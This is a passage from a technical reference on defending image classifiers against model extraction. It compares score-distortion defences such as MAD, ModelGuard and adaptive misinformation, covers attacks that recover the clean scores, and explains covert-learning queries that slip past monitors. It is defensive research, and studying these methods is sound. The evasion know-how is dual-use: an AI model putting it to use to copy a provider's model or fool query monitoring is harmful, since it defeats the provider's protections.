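|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.0% | 9.5% | 10.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.5% | 36.5% | 37.7% | 44.1% | 42.6% | 38.0% |
| CUB200 | 40.3% | 41.8% | 44.6% | 55.6% | 51.7% | 45.9% |

At small budgets, none of the methods has much effect. GRAD² has a clear effect at a budget of 0.5, where the CIFAR-10 copy makes 72% more mistakes than it would without the defence, but the copy is still right 84.5% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also set the budget by limiting how many labels the defence may get wrong. If the target may lose one point of accuracy on CIFAR-10, the copy's error rises to 16.4% with GRAD² and 12.6% with MAD.

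The choice of proxy explains part of the advantage. Distortions designed on a random network transferred very poorly to the attacker's model, while those designed on a proxy trained on the attacker's queries, with early stopping, transferred much better. Mazeika and colleagues, who ran this comparison, suspect that Orekondy and colleagues found random proxies better only because the trained ones in that study had learned from the target's training data. The proxy's architecture again mattered little, since a proxy with a different architecture protected the target against a VGG-16 copy almost as well as a matching one.

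But a provider can train a proxy on the attacker's queries only if it knows which queries those are. Mazeika and colleagues assume for simplicity that the attacker sends all of them in one batch. In practice, they would arrive over weeks, mixed with other users' queries and possibly from several accounts. Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* that this assumption and the hardware needed for the extra training make the method impractical.

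Because the provider can choose any direction z, it could also use z to train a behavior into the copy that would help prove the theft later. Mazeika and colleagues steered a copy into giving a chosen label to one particular image that the attacker had never sent. They had full access to the attacker's weights, so their result shows only what is possible under ideal conditions.

### How the methods compare in other hands

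Khaled and colleagues tested all three methods with an L1 budget of 0.9 and at most one percentage point of lost accuracy. The ranking varied by dataset. For a CIFAR-10 target, the copy's error rose from 18.0% to 19.2% with the reverse sigmoid and to about 21.5% with both MAD and GRAD². For a classifier of house numbers, it rose from 30.9% to 51.1% with the reverse sigmoid, 43.7% with GRAD² and 40.4% with MAD. The reverse sigmoid also did best on the bird photographs.

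The reverse sigmoid was also by far the fastest defence. A CIFAR-100 prediction took 0.09 milliseconds without a defence, 0.10 with the reverse sigmoid, 22 with GRAD² and 499 with MAD. Every customer would wait for these computations, and the provider would pay for the electricity. Khaled and colleagues propose a variant that needs little computation and applies the reverse sigmoid only when the top score passes a threshold. It usually harmed the copy as much with less distortion.

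Tang and colleagues limited the distortion to about 1.0 and kept every label unchanged. Copies trained directly on the distorted scores were 84.9% accurate on CIFAR-10 with the reverse sigmoid and 83.6% with MAD, against 87.3% without a defence. On CUB200 the accuracy fell further, from 71.3% to 57.7% and 49.9% respectively. Attackers who tried to recover the clean scores undid most of this loss.

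### What honest users lose

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match its success rate, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it gives a score of 0.70. Customers rely on this to decide whether the risk of a mistake justifies checking an answer. All three methods deliberately return scores that don't match the success rate.

The reverse sigmoid can even reverse the order of confidence. With the same settings as before (β = 1, γ = 0.2), take three inputs whose clean top scores are 0.70, 0.96 and 0.999:

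| Clean scores | Returned scores |
|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.58, 0.24, 0.18 |
| 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.66, 0.16, 0.18 |
| 0.999, 0.0009, 0.0001 | 0.51, 0.22, 0.27 |

The label is right every time, but the answer the model is surest of comes back with the lowest top score. A customer who sends everything below 0.8 to a human reviewer would now have to review all three. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that lets the 0.999 case through also lets the 0.70 case through. These settings are at the strong end of the range that Orekondy and colleagues tested, and a smaller β would do less harm, but they measured the same effect on real data. At an average distortion of 1.0 on MNIST, the reverse sigmoid's scores had an entropy (a measure of spread) of 3.02 bits, close to the 3.32 bits of ten equal scores, even though the classifier was right on 99.4% of digits. MAD-argmax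 spread the scores less, with an entropy of 1.79 bits.

Misleading scores also make unusual inputs harder to detect, for a related reason. A common test treats an input as unfamiliar if its top score is low. In the table above, this test would flag the most familiar input first.

Customers can still make decisions that depend on the size of a score if the provider keeps its distortion small and publishes the limit. Because the scores always sum to one, an L1 limit of ε lets any single score change by at most ε/2. With a limit of 0.1, a customer who needs a true score above 0.8 can trust any returned score above 0.85. With a limit of 0.5, the true score could be 0.75 even when the returned score is 1.00, so that customer can't safely act on any answer. Khaled and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that acts only when confidence passes a threshold. They consider distortions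 above 1.2 harmful to customers who need reliable scores, but that cutoff looks generous because a distortion of 1.2 can move a score by 0.6.

The defences achieve least at the budgets that such customers could tolerate. At a budget of 0.1, GRAD² raised the copy's error by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on CUB200. *D-ADD* (2025) argues that a provider who distorts everyone's answers must do so mildly to keep honest customers, which limits the defence. *Let Them Steal* (2026) judges perturbation defences hard to deploy wherever the quality of answers matters. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids harming most customers by distorting scores only for accounts that the provider has flagged as suspicious, but customers flagged by mistake still get the distorted scores.

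## Recovering the original scores, and a defence built to resist it

An attacker who knows how a provider distorts its scores can sometimes work out the original scores. In the two strongest recovery attacks on classifiers, the attacker runs the provider's defence themselves, on their own scores, to see how it changes them.

### Training a model to undo the distortion

Tang and colleagues note that Lee and colleagues, who proposed the reverse sigmoid, had already tried recovering clean scores with a neural network. *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a general attack. The attacker first trains several small classifiers, called shadow models, on public images. The attacker can see these models' clean scores and applies the provider's defence to them to get pairs of clean and distorted answers. Another network, the restorer, learns from these pairs to turn distorted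 answers back into clean ones. The attacker then passes the provider's answers through the restorer and trains the copy on the result.

The attacker can make the training pairs without querying the API. Tang and colleagues ran 20 shadow models on the attacker's 50,000 images, which gave a million pairs, and used a three-layer restorer. But training so many extra models takes an amount of computation that Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, consider significant.

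The full version of D-DAE also covers an attacker who doesn't know which defence the provider uses, adding classifiers that predict it from the returned answers. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) describes a similar attack in two stages, which improved the copy's accuracy by up to 82.42% against four defences. It also reports promising results against commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++, whose defences the attackers did not know.

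The restorer learns from the scores of small shadow models. If the target's scores follow a different pattern, the restorer can make the answers worse.

### Averaging every answer that fits

Tang and colleagues proposed a more direct method, the Bayes attack. Several clean answers may lead to the same distorted answer. The best guess at the clean answer, in terms of expected squared error, is the average of these candidates, weighted by how likely each one is. The attacker therefore builds a table of possible clean answers and the distorted answer that the defence gives for each. For every answer from the provider, the attacker finds the rows with closely matching distorted answers and averages their clean answers.

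The reverse sigmoid shows when this works. With the strong settings used earlier (β = 1, γ = 0.2), it turns the clean scores (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) into (0.58, 0.24, 0.18). But it returns the same scores, to two decimals, for these three clean answers:

- (0.762, 0.227, 0.011)
- (0.8423, 0.0007, 0.157)
- (0.9933, 0.0007, 0.006)

If all four are equally likely, their average is (0.82, 0.11, 0.07), which is no closer to the truth than the returned scores. With the milder β of 0.21 that Tang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the formula returns (0.67, 0.21, 0.12), which only the true clean answer could produce. A detailed enough table would then recover that answer almost exactly. The defence protects the scores only if many very different clean answers lead to the same returned answer.

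A complete table would be far too large, so the researchers tested a "partial" Bayes attack that treats each answer separately and lists only clean answers near the true ones. For each of the attacker's 50,000 queries, they generated 20 random variations of the true clean scores and put these in the table.

This test favours the attacker, because a real attacker does not have the true clean scores. Tang and colleagues reply that the attacker can't tell which row belongs to which image, and that they spread the variations widely to imitate real uncertainty. But the table still covers the right region of possible answers, which a real attacker would have to guess. However, a table with only a million rows can give a biased average, so an ideal Bayes attack might do better than the tested one.

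The method assumes that the defence always changes a given clean answer in the same way. If the provider adds fresh random noise, the attacker can first repeat each query and average the answers, but this requires more queries.

### ModelGuard's objective

In the same paper, Tang and colleagues proposed ModelGuard, a defence meant to hold even after the attacker has tried to recover the scores. With Y for all the clean answers, the provider wants to choose the perturbation p so as to

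maximise L( r(p(Y)), Y ),

where r is the attacker's recovery function and L is the training loss, which grows as the recovered scores move away from the clean ones. Every returned answer must also stay within the limits that MAD-argmax observes: an L1 distortion of at most ε, an unchanged top-1 label, and scores that are non-negative and sum to one.

The researchers chose this objective because it also bears on attackers who want the target's weights. Suppose the copy has the same architecture as the target and reproduces the recovered answers exactly. If w is the target's weights and w′ the copy's, then

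‖w′ − w‖² ≥ (2/M) · [ L(r(p(Y)), Y) − L(Y, Y) ],

where M limits how sharply the loss can bend as the weights change. A large error in the recovered scores therefore forces the weights apart. Real neural networks may not satisfy this smoothness assumption, and Tang and colleagues rely on their experiments there.

The provider can't solve the problem directly because it doesn't know which recovery function the attacker will use. The two versions of ModelGuard handle this differently.

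### ModelGuard-W, for attackers who don't recover the scores

ModelGuard-W assumes that the attacker trains on the returned scores more or less as they are. The exact problem is still hard to solve, so Tang and colleagues swap the roles of the clean and returned scores in the loss. The provider then minimises

y′₁ · ln y₁ + y′₂ · ln y₂ + … + y′_C · ln y_C,

where y is the clean answer, y′ the returned one and C the number of classes. This is linear in y′, so standard methods find the best solution. In effect, the provider moves probability from likely classes to unlikely ones until it reaches one of the limits.

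With clean scores of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and a limit of 0.5, the provider moves 0.25 from the first class to the third and returns (0.45, 0.20, 0.35). This badly misleads a naive attacker, but one who knows the rule can move the 0.25 back, since no other clean scores would have produced this answer.

### The lower bound on recovery error

ModelGuard-S assumes instead that the attacker uses the best possible recovery function. It is based on the entropy bound given at the start of this reference, which says that the expected squared recovery error is at least (NC / 2πe) · exp(2h / NC), where N is the number of answers and h is the uncertainty that remains about the clean answers.

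The proof has three steps. First, no recovery function has a lower expected squared error than the average of the clean answers that remain possible, and that average's expected squared error is the sum of their variances. Second, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, this sum is at least NC times a kind of average variance, the determinant of the covariance matrix raised to the power 1/NC. Third, among all distributions with the same covariance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, so high entropy requires a large determinant and therefore a large error.

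An example with a single score shows how tight the bound is. Suppose the attacker can infer from the returned answer only that the clean score lies between 0.3 and 0.7, with every value equally likely. The entropy is ln 0.4, so the bound on the mean squared error is 0.4²/17.08, or 0.0094. The best guess is 0.5, which has a mean squared error of 0.4²/12, or 0.0133. In terms of typical error, the bound is about 0.10 and the best guess is off by about 0.12.

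Tang and colleagues extend the result to the training loss. On average, the loss from the recovered scores exceeds the loss from clean scores by at least

(C·l / 2πe) · exp(2h / NC),

where l is 1/2 for cross-entropy and 1 for mean squared error.

The provider should therefore keep h as large as possible within the distortion limit. This amounts to minimising the mutual information, which measures how much the returned answers reveal about the clean ones. Data compression is almost the same problem, since it aims to store as little information as possible without exceeding a permitted error. Tang and colleagues therefore used a compression technique called vector quantisation, which replaces each group of similar values with one representative value.

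Rounding and returning only the label are also forms of quantisation, with fixed representatives. In their tests, rounding left too many different answers to hide much, while returning only the label distorted the scores too much.

### How ModelGuard-S groups the answers

ModelGuard-S builds its representatives as queries arrive. For each top-1 label, the provider keeps an ordered list of stored answers, empty at first. When a query comes in, the provider:

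1. computes the clean answer and finds the list for its top-1 label;
2. looks for stored answers on that list whose L1 distance from the clean answer is at most ε;
3. adds the clean answer to the end of the list if it finds none;
4. returns the earliest answer on the list that is within ε.

Suppose ε is 0.5 and three images arrive, all with class 1 on top:

| Clean answer | Distance from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | What the provider does | Returned answer |
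|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | – | Stores it as the first answer | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.4 | Reuses the first answer | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) |
| (0.5, 0.05, 0.45) | 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.7 | Stores it as the second answer | (0.5, 0.05, 0.45) |

The API now returns the same scores for the first two images, so the attacker cannot tell them apart with any calculation on those scores.

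The order of the list must stay fixed, or an attacker will learn more from repeated queries. Suppose a fourth image has the clean answer (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), which is 0.4 from the first stored answer and 0.3 from the second. If the provider always returned the nearest stored answer, an attacker who sent this image before the second answer was stored would get (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and would get (0.5, 0.05, 0.45) by sending it again afterwards. The change would show that the image lies between the two, and the average of the two replies, (0.6, 0.125, 0.275), is only 0.2 from the clean answer, closer than either reply. ModelGuard-S returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) both times, because the first stored answer is still within the limit and comes first in the list.

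Tang and colleagues measured this leak in a version that returns the nearest answer. They sent 50,000 images twice, and between 393 and 2,443 of the answers changed, depending on the dataset, which is fewer than 5%. For those images, averaging the two answers cut the error in the recovered scores by about 30% to 45%. Too few answers changed to improve the copy noticeably, but the researchers warn that a larger system might leak more.

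The fixed order also has to be the same for every account. If each account had its own list, an attacker with several accounts could send the same image from each and average the different replies.

### Results on four image classifiers

Tang and colleagues tested the defences on CUB200, CIFAR10, CIFAR100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and Caltech256 (photographs of objects in 256 categories). The attacker's copy had the same architecture as the target and was pretrained on ImageNet, and the attacker sent the target 50,000 public photographs from other collections. The reverse sigmoid, MAD and both versions of ModelGuard all kept to the limits mentioned earlier, a distortion of about 1.0 and an unchanged label.

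Against each defence, they tried seven ways of using the answers, including training directly on the returned scores, keeping only the label, D-DAE, and the partial Bayes attack. The table shows the best copy's accuracy on the target's test set and, for Caltech256, the accuracy of a naive attacker's copy as well.

| Defence | Caltech256, naive | Caltech256, best | CUB200, best | CIFAR100, best | CIFAR10, best |
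|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 83.0% | 71.3% | 66.0% | 87.9% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 76.9% | 82.8% | 71.4% | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| MAD | 66.2% | 82.8% | 71.2% | 65.3% | 87.2% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 76.2% | 82.8% | 71.6% | 65.6% | 87.1% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 79.5% | 81.8% | 66.3% | 64.8% | 87.4% |
| Label only | 72.5% | 75.8% | 53.3% | 61.2% | 86.2% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.0% | 80.8% | 67.7% | 62.5% | 85.6% |
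| ModelGuard-S | 71.7% | 75.2% | 55.6% | 59.7% | 85.4% |
| *Target's own accuracy* | | 85.7% | 82.2% | 75.1% | 93.7% |

Against a strong attacker, the reverse sigmoid, MAD and adaptive misinformation (which gives wrong answers to inputs that look unfamiliar) provide almost no protection. ModelGuard-W is the best defence against a naive attacker on Caltech256, but it loses most of its effect against a strong one. The only defences that still protect the model are ModelGuard-S and returning just the label, and how much they help depends on the dataset. On CUB200, the best copy makes about 55% more mistakes against ModelGuard-S than with no defence. On CIFAR10, the difference in error rate is only 2.5 percentage points, because labels alone are enough to train a good copy when there are just ten classes.

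Part of the recovery may come from the generous table in the partial Bayes attack. D-DAE uses only what a real attacker could have. Against MAD, it raised the copy's accuracy from 66.2% to 80.2% on Caltech256, most of the way to the undefended 83.0%, and from 49.9% to 60.9% on CUB200, about half the loss. Against ModelGuard-W on Caltech256, however, the copy reached only 51.0% with D-DAE, worse than using the returned scores unchanged. It reached 73.2% when the restorer learned from the partial Bayes table instead. An attacker without such a table would do best to discard ModelGuard-W's scores and train on the labels, which gives 72.5%.

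The results differed in tests where the attacker had few real images. The attacker started with 1,000 photographs and altered them to make more queries, guided by the partly trained copy. On Caltech256, the copy reached only 63.2% accuracy without a defence. MAD cut this to 8.5% for a naive attacker and 36.3% for the best one, perhaps because misleading scores harm both the copy's training and the choice of the next queries.

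### The comparison with labels alone

ModelGuard-S can't protect the target better than returning only the label does, although it seems to on three of the four datasets in the table. It never changes the top-1 label, so an attacker can ignore the scores and use whatever attack worked best against labels alone.

In that attack, called the "smoothing attack", the attacker queries three randomly cropped or flipped versions of each photograph and averages the answers. If the API labels two versions "dog" and one "wolf", the average is a rough confidence score of two-thirds dog and one-third wolf. Against ModelGuard-S, Tang and colleagues averaged the returned scores but did not try averaging the labels alone. An attacker who did so would match the label-only results, so the figures for ModelGuard-S should be at least 75.8% on Caltech256, 61.2% on CIFAR100 and 86.2% on CIFAR10. For the same reason,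 ModelGuard-W's figure on CIFAR10 rises to 86.2%.

The smoothing attack also needs three times as many queries. If the attacker sends each photograph only once, the best copy does worse on every dataset when the API returns only labels than when it uses ModelGuard-S. On Caltech256, for example, the copy reaches 73.2% with labels alone and 75.2% with ModelGuard-S, and on CUB200 it reaches 49.1% and 55.6%. A provider who cares only about protection should therefore return just the label. ModelGuard-S makes sense if customers need scores and can accept rough ones.

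### What customers get from the grouped scores

Tang and colleagues tested whether customers could still use ModelGuard-S's top score to detect unfamiliar inputs. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher top score than an unfamiliar one. AUROC is 0.5 if the scores are useless, as they are when the provider returns only labels. It stayed at 0.8 or higher with a distortion limit of up to 0.75, and in most cases it stayed above 0.7, which they consider acceptable, with a limit of up to 1.5. ModelGuard-S's grouping of answers also takes very little time, whereas ModelGuard-W, like MAD, slowed responses considerably.

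But these scores are no longer reliable probabilities. Suppose the first stored answer for a class is close to (1, 0, 0, …). If an image's clean top score is t, its answer lies about 2 × (1 − t) from the stored one. With a limit of 1.0, every image of that class with a top score of at least 0.5 comes back with a score near 1. A customer who sends cases below 0.8 to a human reviewer would send none of these images for review. The score a customer receives also depends on which image arrived first, possibly from a different customer.

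### How far the guarantee reaches

The entropy bound holds for any perturbation, but it gives ModelGuard-S less protection than it seems to. As written, the bound is zero. The scores in each answer sum to one, so anyone who knows all but one of them knows the last exactly, and a quantity known exactly has an entropy of minus infinity. The provider also returns the first answer of each group unchanged, so those scores are known exactly too. Both problems are technical and can be fixed by leaving one score per answer, and all the unchanged answers, out of the calculation. The bound is then useful for the remaining scores.

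More seriously, Tang and colleagues did not prove how large h remains when the attacker chooses the queries. Their experiments show that recovery gets worse as the number of groups falls, which fits the theory but isn't a guarantee. For a simple enough model, an attacker can eliminate the uncertainty.

The logistic regression used earlier, with weights (2, −1) and a bias of 0.5, gave scores of 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378 on three queries. With ε = 0.5, the first two answers are too far apart to share a group, at a distance of about 0.60, and the third has a different label. If no other customer has used the service yet, the provider therefore returns all three unchanged, and the attacker can solve for the exact weights.

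With ε = 1.0, the first two queries share a group, and both return 0.622. The attacker can still use the halving search to find the decision boundary from the labels, which determines the weights up to a common scale factor. The exact score of 0.622 at the first query then fixes that factor. ModelGuard-S therefore reveals more here than an API that returns only labels. But logistic regression is the easiest target, and this calculation does not apply to a deep network.

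The bound also does not apply to the finished copy, so copying can succeed even when the theorem holds. Chen, Zhu and colleagues cite the same theorem in support of QUEEN, a defence that watches a user's queries and distorts the answers once the queries cover too much of a class. On CIFAR-10, QUEEN reduced a naive attacker's copy to 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. The partial Bayes attack brought the copy back to 84.2%, compared with 87.4% without a defence. QUEEN also lowered the target's accuracy by almost three points.

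### Later tests of the attacks and of ModelGuard

Chen, Zhu and colleagues also repeated the comparison for the older defences on CIFAR-10. The partial Bayes attack reached 87.2% against MAD and 85.9% against the reverse sigmoid, close to the undefended 87.4%, as in the earlier results. Against ModelGuard-W, the best copy reached 85.2%. They did not test ModelGuard-S because, they say, ModelGuard-W outperforms it in most cases. Tang and colleagues' results show that this is true against weak attackers but not against the strongest.

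In *Neural Honeytrace*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested both recovery attacks against a watermark that also changes the returned scores, so that a copy can later be traced to the original model. The partial Bayes attack raised the copy's accuracy on all four datasets, for example from 74.8% to 80.2% on Caltech256 and from 42.6% to 54.5% on CUB200. D-DAE was much less reliable. It raised accuracy to 52.7% on CUB200, but made almost no difference on Caltech256 and cut accuracy on CIFAR10 from 83.2% to 61.1%.

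No attack published in 2025 or 2026 appears to target the grouping in ModelGuard-S specifically. *FlowGuard* (2026) notes that neither ModelGuard nor the older score-based defences prevent extraction from hard labels, so attackers have little need for such an attack.

Wang and colleagues, who developed the Caliber defence, give a more general reason why limiting the recovery of the original scores doesn't limit copying. An attacker trains the copy on many different inputs, so the errors in individual answers can partly cancel out. Wang and colleagues' theorem covers only the recovery of scores for a single input, and they state that nobody has yet proved a minimum number of queries for copying a model under such defences.

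## Answering suspicious queries differently, and a proof that this cannot always work

Distorting every answer to stop a few attackers makes the service worse for all customers. Other defences try to identify suspicious queries and alter only the answers to those queries. Most rely on the fact that attackers seldom have the right data. For example, someone who wants to copy a dog-breed classifier may lack a large collection of dog photographs and send pictures of cats instead.

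### Adaptive misinformation

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, found that a CIFAR-10 classifier gave mostly high top scores to ordinary test pictures and mostly low ones to attackers' queries. This was true whether the attacker sent unrelated photographs (Knockoff Nets) or altered copies of a few real pictures. Their defense therefore uses the top score to measure how familiar an input is, and gives wrong answers to unfamiliar inputs.

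The provider runs two models. One is the ordinary classifier f. During training, the provider also shows it unrelated images and rewards it for spreading its scores evenly across the classes, which makes unfamiliar inputs easier to spot. The other is a misinformation model f̂, which learns from the same labelled pictures but aims to give the correct class as little probability as possible. For an input x, the customer receives

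y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x), where α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν · (y_max − τ))).

Here y_max is f's top score, τ is a threshold that the provider chooses, and ν sets how abruptly the answer changes from one model to the other. The two models count equally when y_max equals τ. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, so f̂'s share of the answer falls from 99.3% when y_max is half a percentage point below τ to 0.7% when it is half a point above.

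Suppose τ is 0.8. The API returns clean scores of (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) unchanged, but it replaces clean scores of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) with f̂'s answer, which might be (0.02, 0.38, 0.60). MAD instead moves the clean scores towards a misleading answer, so its output still resembles the clean scores.

A higher threshold misleads more attackers but also more customers. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested adaptive misinformation against an attacker who sent 50,000 unrelated images and trained a copy with the same architecture as the target. On Flowers-17, a set of photographs of 17 kinds of flower, a threshold that left the target 91% accurate limited the copy to 14.3% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. With MAD, the copy reached 63.6% for the same loss of accuracy in the target. When the researchers made MAD stronger, the target's accuracy fell to zero while copies on MNIST and Flowers-17 stayed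 close to 50%. They report that adaptive misinformation can cut a copy's accuracy by up to 40% while lowering the target's by less than 0.5%, and that it takes less than twice the computation of an undefended model.

The advantage was smaller against the attacker who altered a few real pictures. That attacker sometimes did better by keeping only the labels, and adaptive misinformation then matched MAD or slightly beat it. In the later tests described above, attackers who tried to recover the clean scores got copies within a percentage point of undefended accuracy.

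### Reversing the copy's training

QUEEN, which distorts answers once a user's queries have covered too much of a class, chooses its wrong answers by their effect on the copy. Suppose the copy currently gives scores c to an input and the clean scores are y. Training moves the copy's scores in the direction y − c. Chen and colleagues, who designed QUEEN, prove that the provider can reverse this by returning

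ỹ = 2c − y,

because ỹ − c is then c − y. If the copy gives (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and the clean scores are (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the provider returns (0.10, 0.50, 0.40). The copy should have raised its score for class 1 and now lowers it by just as strong a push.

The provider has to estimate c with a proxy model because it cannot see the copy. The formula can also give impossible scores. If the copy gives class 1 a score of 0.20, the provider would have to return −0.30, so it can achieve only a partial reversal.

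Chen and colleagues also link the quality of the copy to η, the number of sensitive queries that the provider has answered honestly. By capping η, the provider can in theory keep the copy's error above a minimum. But this assumes that the attacker learns only from honest answers. An attacker who can recover clean scores from distorted ones can train on more clean scores than the cap allows. This is consistent with the results of the partial Bayes attack, which undid most of QUEEN's protection on CIFAR-10.

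### Who receives the wrong answers

The setting that held the Flowers-17 copy to 14.3% accuracy also lowered the target's own accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%. For about seven in every hundred ordinary flower photographs, the API replaced a correct label with a deliberately wrong one, so customers saw nearly five times as many mistakes.

These mistakes affect customers whose inputs the model scores with low confidence. A sharp photograph of a common flower gets the model's unaltered answer, while a blurred photograph, or one of an unusual variety, may get misinformation. The test also understates the harm, because its pictures come from the same collection as the training data. A customer with a different camera, or a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training set, could have most of their inputs flagged.

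The defence also hides a warning from honest customers. The provider trained f to give nearly equal scores to all classes on unfamiliar inputs, and a customer who saw such scores would know to ask a human expert, but the defence shows f̂'s scores instead. Kariyappa and Qureshi consider an attacker who tries to tell the two models apart by their confidence and trains only on the answers that seem to come from f. To stop this, they suggest making f̂'s scores sharper, or f's scores flatter, until the two look alike. An honest customer could then no longer tell them apart either, and sharpening would give the person with the rare input a confident wrong answer.

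### Attackers who look like customers

The simplest way round such a detector is to send ordinary inputs. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* found that the success of current attacks depends largely on having inputs like the target's training data. When an attacker mixed such inputs with unrelated images to save money, the unrelated images added little. When the attacker had only images like the training data, the target did no more than label them, and it was not always the cheapest way to get labels. A detector of unusual queries therefore works best against the attackers who would have made the worst copies anyway.

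Kariyappa and Qureshi state that they are defending against an attacker with little suitable data. That assumption was more natural in 2019 than it is today, because an attacker can now use a public image generator to make pictures of each class. Generated images are still less useful than similar real ones for training a copy, as the label-only attacks showed.

A provider can also train the served model to be hard to copy from any queries, without assuming that attackers' queries look unusual. This is a nested optimization problem. The inner problem finds the best copy an attacker could train on the model's answers. The outer problem adjusts the model so that this copy does badly while the model's own answers to ordinary inputs stay close to the original ones. The provider does not know what the attacker will send, so it can use altered versions of its own images as stand-ins. It can also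 answer with a group of models with different architectures, so that the defence does not depend on a single one.

This spares honest users with rare inputs from being singled out, and it stops attackers with suitable images from escaping the defence simply by looking normal. But the provider still wants the labels on ordinary inputs to be right, and an attacker who sends ordinary inputs receives those same labels. Label-only attacks therefore still limit the defence.

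Attackers can also split their queries among many accounts. This weakens defences that keep a record for each user, but not adaptive misinformation, which evaluates each query separately. If a provider starts distorting answers after 1,000 sensitive queries from one account, an attacker who needs 50,000 can open 50 accounts. If the provider instead counts everybody's queries together, honest customers use up the allowance too. AI companies therefore try to link accounts that belong to the same user.

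### What a monitoring defence would have to guarantee

Providers and attackers have kept responding to each other's methods in this way without either side proving anything. Karchmer sought proofs in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, which groups many of the providers' methods under one definition. An observational defence tries to detect copying by analysing the distribution of a client's queries (which inputs the client sends, how often, and how they relate to one another). It should be complete, meaning that it serves honest clients freely, and sound, meaning that it stops clients who try to copy the model.

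Achieving both properties at once is difficult, although either is easy alone. A provider can make its defence complete by serving everyone, or sound by serving nobody.

One route to both starts from the difference between learning from random examples and learning from chosen queries. In learning theory, a class of functions is PAC-learnable (probably approximately correct) if an efficient algorithm can closely approximate any function in the class from random examples alone. Some classes are hard to learn this way but easy to learn by asking well-chosen questions.

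*Lecture 19* (Ozer and Yun, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, gives a standard example. The target holds a secret string s of n bits. A client sends another string a of the same length, and the target counts the positions where both strings have a 1. It returns 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd, but occasionally returns the wrong bit. If the client's strings are random, the best known algorithm needs about 2^(n/log n) steps to find s, which is impractical for large n.

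A client who can choose the strings finds s quickly. Suppose s is 1010 and the client sends 0110. The only shared 1 is in the third position, so the answer is 1. The client then flips the first bit and sends 1110, which shares two 1s with s, so the answer changes to 0. The first bit of s must be 1. Flipping the second bit instead gives 0010, and the answer stays at 1, so the second bit of s is 0. If one answer in ten is wrong, each comparison is right at least 80% of the time, and the client can repeat the comparison from other starting strings and take a majority vote. The number of queries grows only slightly faster than n.

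This attack is easy to spot because the client keeps sending pairs of strings that differ in a single bit. Kariyappa and Qureshi describe monitors that look for this kind of closeness between a user's successive queries.

A provable defence seems possible if honest clients send random strings and the provider refuses anyone whose queries do not look random. Accepted clients can then learn only what they could from random examples. If that is not enough to learn the model, nobody can copy it, and honest clients lose nothing. Karchmer uses this argument to show that complete and sound defences are secure, as long as the model is hard to learn from random examples in the typical case and not just the worst case.

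### Covert Learning

The argument fails if a client can choose useful queries that nobody can tell apart from random ones. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, showed how to do this for several classes of functions. Their motivating example is a biologist who runs experiments in a laboratory where everybody can watch, but wants to be the only one who learns anything from them. They point out that the same method lets an attacker evade a provider's query monitoring.

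A covert learning algorithm must meet two requirements. With high probability, the learner must produce a model nearly as good as the best one in the class it is considering. The record of queries and answers must also reveal nothing beyond what random examples would reveal. Formally, there must be an efficient program that sees only random examples and can produce a fake record that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real one.

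The main technique is to mask each query. With the same secret, 1010, the learner might proceed as follows:

1. It sends three random strings, 1101, 0111 and 1011, and receives the answers 1, 1 and 0.
2. It secretly picks the first two and adds them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, which gives the mask 1010. The answer for a sum of strings is the sum of their answers, so the answer for the mask must be 1 + 1 = 0.
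3. It wants to ask about 0010, which would reveal the third bit of s. Adding the mask turns this into 1000.
4. It flips a randomly chosen bit, here the last, and sends 1001.
5. The target returns 1. The learner subtracts the mask's answer, 0, and concludes that the third bit of s is 1.

The provider sees only 1101, 0111, 1011 and 1001. The last string differs from two of the others in a single bit, but with strings this short that often happens by chance. With four bits, the provider could also try every possible selection of earlier strings. With hundreds of bits, such close pairs almost never occur among the queries, and the random flips keep the provider from quickly working out the learner's secret selection. Each bit of the mask is a parity (an odd-or-even answer) determined by that selection, and the flips make some of these answers wrong. To tell masked queries from random ones, the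 provider would have to solve the same kind of problem that protects s.

Cryptographers call this problem Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) and assume that no efficient algorithm solves it. The stronger, subexponential version of the assumption is that even an algorithm allowed 2^(n^c) steps, for some fixed c between 0 and 1, would fail.

The flipped bits can also make the learner's answer wrong. The flip in step 4 did not affect the result because the last bit of s is 0, but flipping the first or third bit would have made it wrong. Canetti and Karchmer therefore start with secrets with few 1s and use few flips, so that the learner can still decode the answers.

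Decision trees take more work to copy. A tree's answers tend to match the parities of certain small groups of input bits more or less often than chance. If the learner knows these groups, it can combine their parities into a formula that predicts the tree's answers. The learner cannot decode any single masked query to an arbitrary tree, but it can find the groups by combining the results of many queries. The noise hides groups larger than about log n bits, but the smaller ones are enough to predict nearly as well as the best decision tree of polynomial size, whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

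### The theorem

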